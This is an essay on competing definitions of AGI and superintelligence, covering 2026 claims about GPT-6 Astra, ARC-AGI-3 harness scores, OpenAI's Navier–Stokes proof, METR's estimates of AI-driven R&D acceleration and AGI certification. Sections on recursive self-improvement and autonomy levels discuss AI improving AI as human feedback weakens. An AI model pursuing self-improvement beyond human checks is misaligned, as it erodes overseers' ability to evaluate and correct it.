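| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
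| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 (this cell is ASI) |

The calculator is at Level 0 because it isn't AI, however well it does arithmetic. Morris and colleagues call their placement of examples approximate, and Deep Blue looks a level too low for a program that beat the world chess champion. They also say that Legg's and Shanahan's definitions of AGI best match Competent AGI on their grid, and that the OpenAI Charter's is closer to Exceptional AGI. The Charter's placement is debatable, because a system at the 60th percentile outperforms most skilled workers.

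A hypothetical model tested on ten cognitive tasks shows how the grid works. It beats every human at mathematics and reaches the 99th percentile in programming. It reaches the 90th percentile in translation, summarizing, legal research and medical diagnosis, and the 60th in tutoring and project planning. It is no better than an unskilled person at learning a new skill over several weeks or at knowing when to ask for help.

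| Level | Tasks at this level or above |
|---|---|
| Superhuman | 1 of 10 |
| Exceptional | 2 of 10 |
| Expert | 6 of 10 |
| Competent | 8 of 10 |
| Emerging | 10 of 10 |

Morris and colleagues say a general system must reach a level on "most" tasks to be rated at that level. The model is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means 80%, and only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. They decline to set a figure, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%. They also call learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help "key prerequisites" for generality. If a system has to pass those two tasks, the model is an Emerging AGI whatever the percentage.

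The grid also needs an agreed list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left for later work. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes a step toward one by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, because a developer can choose to give a very capable system little freedom.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely once there is |
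|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
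| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does subtasks | AI for scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A law firm could use the imaginary model as a consultant that answers lawyers' questions, or let it run a case and request guidance from a lawyer (Level 4). The model's performance rating would be the same either way, but Level 4 would be riskier because this model is bad at identifying when it needs guidance.

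### One expert or ten thousand agents?

Under this scheme, an ASI does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. No single person is the best at all of them, since the best surgeon is unlikely to be the best composer. But the scheme compares the AI with individuals, and people do most difficult work in groups. A system could write better code than any programmer and still take longer than a large company to produce an operating system.

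*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It also comes mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Its ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of human work. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

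OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a good test of these comparisons. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

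OpenAI's staff steered the work, which makes it Level 4 on the autonomy scale. They chose the problem and asked separate groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth or that they can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

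Whether the result was superhuman depends partly on what counts as the AI. The whole system solved a problem that no mathematician had solved, alone or in a team. But OpenAI's account doesn't show that one agent could have solved it. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they started from what human mathematicians had already published.

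It seems fairer to compare the system with human mathematicians on the same budget. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it was $5 million, that would pay 25 mathematicians $200,000 each for a year, and few people would have expected them to settle this problem in that time. By that standard, the system was superhuman at this problem even if each agent was not.

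This result doesn't make the system a superintelligence. Bostrom's and Genewein and colleagues' definitions both cover virtually all domains, and this was one problem in a field where a computer can check the answer. Even a collective superintelligence has to excel "across many very general domains", according to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry based on Bostrom's book. OpenAI also tried the other open Millennium Prize problems, then moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so we can infer little from the result about how often the system would succeed.

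Genewein and colleagues would count millions of copies of an AI as a single ASI, which is reasonable because users care about the result, not how many programs produced it. But their definition specifies the human side in detail (how many experts, for how long, with which tools) and sets no budget for the AI. A definition that allows copies should also limit what they cost. Otherwise, if a company spent $10 billion on copies to beat the experts at one task, its AI would pass that part of the test even though the company might never be able to afford to do it again.

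### Why AI might not stop at the human level

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 20 watts, and computers have neither limit. Genewein and colleagues list further advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can read several books in seconds, and its owner can pause it or copy it with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs.

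They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined increase of 11.25-fold. They also expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, even without growth in spending. At that rate, a $5 million run like the Navier–Stokes one would cost about $20,000 in four years and $1,200 in six. A small university department could then afford work that only a few companies can afford today, even if the best models had not improved.

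The distance from AGI to superintelligence depends on how each is defined. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks already, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time its weakest abilities reach the human level, its strongest might be far beyond it. LeCun's superhuman adaptable intelligence exceeds people by definition, so the gap between it and superintelligence is much smaller.

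One good reason to think the human level might be a real obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from human writing, which uses concepts people invented. If models can only recombine those concepts, they may stall near the human level. The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against this, since it went beyond anything in the human literature, but a new proof doesn't necessarily need new concepts. Even if individual models stalled, their owners could still run more and faster copies.

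### When would self-improvement become an explosion?

In the modern version of Good's argument, AI needs to be able to do AI research, but it doesn't have to surpass people at everything. Better AI would then speed up the research, which would produce better AI, in a process called recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies AI risks, says the term often refers to a fully automated process. Genewein and colleagues use it more broadly, for any loop in which AI helps to improve AI.

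Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that every time AI doubles in ability, AI research goes twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if it needs 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much research as the one before.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
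|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 48 months. Taken literally, this means ability would become infinite within four years. This is the mathematical meaning of a "singularity", but no real process reaches one, because something such as chips or electricity runs short first. In the second row progress is steady, and in the third it slows down even though AI keeps making research faster. AI can therefore speed up AI research without causing an explosion in ability.

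Parts of the work that AI can't speed up also limit the loop. If 80% of AI research became instant and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. Genewein and colleagues note that even very fast digital researchers must wait for large experiments to finish, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will.

Another limit is feedback. A system that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change helped, which is harder to find once people can no longer judge the work. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. But the studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Wen names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.

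### How much AI research is automated?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a standard test, Claude must speed up code that trains a small model. The best model achieved a 52-fold speedup in April, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

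AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken the wrong approach, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. That is progress, but because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

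OpenAI reported similar results in September, when it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". In August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

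Whether the models are improving faster matters more than the amount of code and agent time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

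These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly have clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, eight times as much code with roughly twice the progress is what one would expect if writing code was never the main bottleneck in research.

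Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration could also be a one-time gain. If handing most of the coding to AI doubled the pace of progress and later models added nothing further, progress would stay at the new pace. The pace keeps rising only in the top row of the table above. METR would have to keep measuring to find out whether Anthropic is in that row. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an immediate slowdown.

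Skeptics also question who is doing the improving. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" refers to, and points out that the METR report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Genewein and colleagues answer that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. That settles what the word means, but Salvaggio's question is still useful, because what improves itself at present is a company, with thousands of employees and a huge supply of chips as well as its models. Good imagined a machine that could design its successor alone, and none of the 2026 evidence shows one.

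## Has AGI already arrived, and who decides?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Others looked at the same model and mostly the same test scores, and concluded that it was not AGI.

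### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was the more careful of the two. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to look back and date AGI to "about this time", and possibly to Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

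AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), however, reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". The article wrongly attributes the phrase to OpenAI's Charter. Even if Brockman did use it, the phrase doesn't supply a test, as Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age.

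According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and that it had arrived. His September post again said AGI had arrived but didn't mention creating a company. TechSpot (2026) reports that on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he dismissed the milestone as senseless because AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks", though most people call AI with that limit narrow AI.

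Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right that Huang hadn't defined his terms. Plenty of evidence about Astra existed by then, but Huang's post was mostly about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used.

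### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Brockman publicized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than any other result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that François Chollet's ARC Prize foundation built to test how well a system learns something new. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for puzzle skill, and people could solve every game.

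The benchmark also counts actions, because a program that tries everything will eventually find the answer. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline on average. Since the baseline excludes people who didn't finish the level, this is a stronger result than beating the typical player.

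Astra's two very different scores come from running it with two different harnesses, the software around the model. The standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
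|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Which score to use depends on the question. Any developer can use the memory features, so 99.9% is a fair score to use when asking whether people can now build a system that masters these games. The standard harness is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%,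 which is still a large improvement. The same article says that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had previously scored 30.2%, cleared every level. Opus 5 came out in July, so if mastering ARC-AGI-3 were enough for AGI, AGI would have existed before Astra.

Other models soon caught up. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for the better of the two models. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

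ARC Prize does not consider any of this proof of AGI, and had said so before Astra existed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn a game ordinary people can learn is missing a human skill, so a low score is good evidence against AGI. But a high score shows only that the system has this particular skill, and much of what people learn to do is far messier than games with fixed rules, definite goals and actions that always have the same effect. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra didn't do.

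It is also unclear whether "efficiently" refers to actions or cost. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts.

### Near-perfect mathematics and mediocre office work

Astra's other scores are uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. The AutomationBench score was the highest in OpenAI's table and more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's.

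Astra is plausibly superhuman at mathematics, since few mathematicians could solve problems at that level in so many different fields. But we can't conclude that it is subhuman at office work, because OpenAI's table gives no human score for AutomationBench. Astra would be far behind a capable office worker who scored 90%, but ahead of one who scored 30%. Nearly every definition of AGI compares AI with people, so a score without a human baseline is weaker evidence about whether a system is AGI than it seems.

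Astra did less well on broader averages. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 61.2, just above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and behind Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7. According to The Next Web, the magazine Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five metrics in its launch post after publishing it. For example, OpenAI changed Astra's rate of made-up answers on one internal test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and an outside specialist told Fortune that last-minute changes are normal.

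AGI Society also cautions against crediting one system with the best results of several. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came out within days of Astra, but a more capable internal model produced it.

### Ten abilities and one average

A standard battery of tests would make these arguments shorter, and the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025 is an attempt at one. It compares an AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities:

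- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* says the two models lost many of their points on the last seven abilities in the list.

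The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no score for Astra or any other later model. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would do much better than GPT-5 at reasoning about new problems. It is less clear that Astra would do better on long-term memory. In Codex, it can keep notes and search through earlier parts of a long job, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that these tools only cover up a weak memory. Forrester observed that what Astra learned during an ARC-AGI-3 game was lost when the run ended.

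Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system can score 90% in total while scoring zero on storing memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give that system zero, while a system that scores 90% on every ability would still get 90%. But GPT-5 and a pocket calculator would also both get zero, so the geometric mean doesn't measure the progress between them. It might be better to keep the ordinary average but require a minimum score for each ability. Someone would have to choose that minimum, and working with a system that scores 50% on memory would be very different from working with one that scores 90%.

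### The case that AGI was already here

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AI had already reached general intelligence. The four academics start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They assume that people have general intelligence and then ask what we require of people before calling them generally intelligent.

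We don't require perfection or mastery of every field for general intelligence, since experts make mistakes and nobody has mastered every field. Chen and colleagues add that a general intelligence doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass humans. They think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. In a 2025 study, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary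 scientific discovery, which we don't demand of people because hardly anyone achieves it. Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers and so were generally intelligent.

Much of their comment answers objections. They say an AI that acts only when asked is like the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent without choosing its own questions. To those who think intelligence needs a body, they reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, so this reply works only for people who already define intelligence by what a system can do.

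Philosophers raised further problems in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues' own definition refers to human tasks, so they can't easily dismiss an appeal to human motor abilities as "anthropocentric bias". They could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, as many definitions do. Will Conner thought the Delphi reply was too quick, because general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals when the situation changes, and Chen and colleagues assume that it doesn't when they make the comparison with an oracle.

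Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behavior. In principle, a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin thinks we can properly count that as evidence. Such a table could never exist, because there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 letters and spaces and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. A practical version of the worry is that a model may have seen the answers in training. Success on unfamiliar games would be good evidence against this, but in February the models had not achieved it.

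### The reply, and what has changed since

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their Nature reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term has always meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on particular benchmarks are poor evidence of it because companies can train their models for the tests.

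They also argue that the same behavior can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then sort new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back and the models answered confidently. Two systems that agree on ordinary cases may therefore disagree on unusual ones, which is a good reason to care how a system reaches its answers. But researchers found this difference by testing the models on unusual cases, so it is an argument for better tests of behavior.

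Later results have made parts of the reply outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical discoveries as rapid recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. But many people had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. They also said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof over 88 hours. They called models brittle outside familiar tests, but Astra later learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people.

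Other parts still hold. People had to direct OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra's work wasn't reliable enough to meet Epoch AI's standards. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which can't be checked yet.

Later evidence is also mixed for the argument by Chen and colleagues, although the case for AGI is better now than when they made it in February. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI has reached their top tier in mathematics, which they didn't claim then. But in May, models newer than the ones they were writing about scored less than 1% on games that members of the public could solve. The standard harness may partly explain the low scores, but they still suggest that the February models lacked something most people would include in general intelligence.

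### Verdicts on Astra

| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably not | Physical work counts, and much of Astra's office work needs a person to correct it |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Impossible to say | It specifies no people, tasks or test |
| Huang's in March (can create a billion-dollar company) | Not shown | Nobody has pointed to such a company |
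| Marcus | No | It isn't reliable enough, and Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks in his bet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It has no published score, and long-term memory is probably still weak |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of skill, and Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Arguable | It depends on which tasks count and how many are "most" |
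| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They thought that earlier models already qualified |
| Forrester | Yes, "barely competent" | It builds its own tools and learns within a session |
| SAI (LeCun and co-authors) | No | It can't learn to exceed people at physical tasks |

Marcus made his remark about the ten tasks in his first reaction to Astra, which *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes, and qualified it with "as far as I know". Forrester, a consultancy, complains that Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition of AGI but then judged Astra by the tasks in his bet, several of which sound more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism of his consistency is fair, but Astra hasn't met either standard.

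Forrester's own verdict is the oddest in the table. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, but the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra may well have reached that stage, but a closely supervised system that works in one domain is neither general nor autonomous, so Forrester's "yes" is compatible with nearly everyone else's "no".

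Chen and colleagues' claim that Astra is an AGI is more interesting because it comes from a real disagreement about what AGI requires. They don't require autonomy or lasting memory, and they forgive errors because people make them too. Anyone who accepts those choices should probably agree with their conclusion. The negative verdicts mostly depend on requirements they rejected, such as reliability or physical skill.

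### Who gains from an early or late declaration

Nvidia had a large financial stake in Astra's success. According to The Next Web, it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion of shares in its customers. Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were "coming online next". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data center there and was trying to raise about $3 billion at the time.

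If Huang hoped to lift Nvidia's share price, he didn't succeed. Roytburg reports that Nvidia fell 2% the next trading day, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. An analyst explained that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which helps the companies that depend on it most. Nvidia, the analyst said, was already so large that investors doubted it could keep growing as fast.

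Talk of an AGI era makes OpenAI's product sound historic, but it also invites people to ask whether the company should be selling it. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Aguilera Briones points out that an economic definition lets a company tell investors that AI is about to do most work, while telling regulators that AI hasn't done so yet.

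Skeptics and referees have interests as well. Marcus has publicly bet against AGI arriving by the end of 2027 and has spent years arguing that current methods won't produce it. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, so it would have less to do if the gap closed. Forrester's announcement that AGI has arrived ends with an invitation for clients to book a guidance session. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they do mean we should give more weight to a claim when whoever makes it wrote down the standard before seeing the result, as ARC Prize did when it said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

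### Who could certify AGI?

No regulator currently certifies AGI, and anyone who wanted to would need a suitable definition. Aguilera Briones proposes the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) for assessing candidate definitions. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether it gives a clear test, requires breadth, says how autonomous the system must be, specifies the comparison group, and sets a standard whose meaning stays the same over time.

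| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people on a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
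| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The definition in the top row is the easiest for an existing system to meet and the worst standard, because whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks afterward. Aguilera Briones tests the framework on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. "Well-educated adult" sounds like the demanding definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers all ten abilities, but the claim is based only on tasks that AI does well.

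Some of the ratings are debatable. Aguilera Briones rates the Charter as partial on autonomy because it leaves the matter unstated, but the Charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous". "Partial" may still be right, since it's unclear how autonomous "highly" is. One person assigned all the ratings, and no independent raters have repeated the exercise. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry at that time scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of Chollet's benchmark, while Astra scores 95%.

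The more original part of DAF-AGI is an audit of who controls a definition. It covers who wrote the standard, who profits from the result, who decides whether a system has met the standard, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the standard later. The Charter does badly because OpenAI wrote the definition, has money at stake, and can revise it internally. ARC Prize does better because it is a nonprofit that publishes its methods and tests other organizations' models, although it designs each new version of its benchmark.

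The bet between Marcus and Brundage looks surprisingly good when judged by the same questions. The two men wanted opposite results, agreed on the tasks years in advance, and left the decision to a panel of judges. The tasks are a strange definition of AGI, but a public body could copy the procedure by having skeptics and enthusiasts write a standard together.

Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that import their definitions from foreign companies. A government might own its data centers and still regulate AI by a threshold that a foreign laboratory wrote and can change. Aguilera Briones calls the ability to avoid this "definitional sovereignty". A country can adopt a foreign standard and keep this sovereignty if it can examine the standard, contest changes, do its own certification and withdraw when necessary. Handing the definition to a domestic ministry or a favored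 national company doesn't solve the problem if nobody can challenge them either.

*The Relativity of AGI* proves that no computer program can examine the code of every possible AI system and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI, but this does not rule out certification. Computer scientists have known for decades that the same limit applies to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they ever stop, yet engineers still check particular programs successfully. A certifier would need to test only the few systems that someone claims are AGI, and could accept a small risk of error, as medical regulators do when they approve a drug on the basis of trials.

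Financial markets could in theory provide independent evidence of whether AGI has arrived. The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg that AGI would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation), which should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. If investors expected growth of 10%, real rates would be near 10%. They were far below that in September, and Astra hardly moved them. But real rates reflect how much growth investors expect, not what AI can do. A system could match people at every cognitive task and leave rates low if investors thought regulation or slow adoption would limit its effect.

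That leaves testing by an independent body, which would have to settle many details beforehand. Suppose a regulator had decided in August to make 90% on ARC-AGI-3 one of its requirements for AGI, without mentioning harnesses. In September, OpenAI could have cited ARC Prize's own results to show that Astra passed with 99.9%, and a rival could have cited them to show that Astra failed with 62.7%.

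## How does the definition change the forecast date?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how fast the forecaster thinks AI is improving and which definition of AGI they use. Forecasters who agree about the speed of progress can still give dates many years apart because they define AGI differently. Even when they name the same year, they may be expecting very different systems.

### One curve, two finish lines

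Imagine two forecasters who both rely on METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The lenient forecaster will call a system AGI once it succeeds at least half the time on most tasks. The strict forecaster wants 99% success on nearly all tasks. They agree on everything else:

- The horizon for 50% success doubles every four months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this estimate in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
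- If a task is ten times shorter, the AI's odds of success are four times better. This fits METR's figures for one recent model, whose 80% horizon (odds of 4 to 1) was about a tenth of its 50% horizon (odds of 1 to 1).
- Just over half of all tasks take a skilled person 8 hours or less, and 95% take 160 hours or less, about a month's work. These lengths are only illustrative.

The lenient forecaster's AGI arrives when the 50% horizon reaches 8 hours. The strict forecaster requires the AI to handle tasks 20 times as long, which takes another 4.3 doublings. The strict forecaster also requires a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1. With the odds changing by a factor of four for every tenfold change in task length, those odds require a 50% horizon about 2,000 times as long as the task (log 99 ÷ log 4 is 3.3, and 10^3.3 is about 2,000). That takes 11 more doublings, so the two dates are 15.3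 doublings apart, or just over five years.

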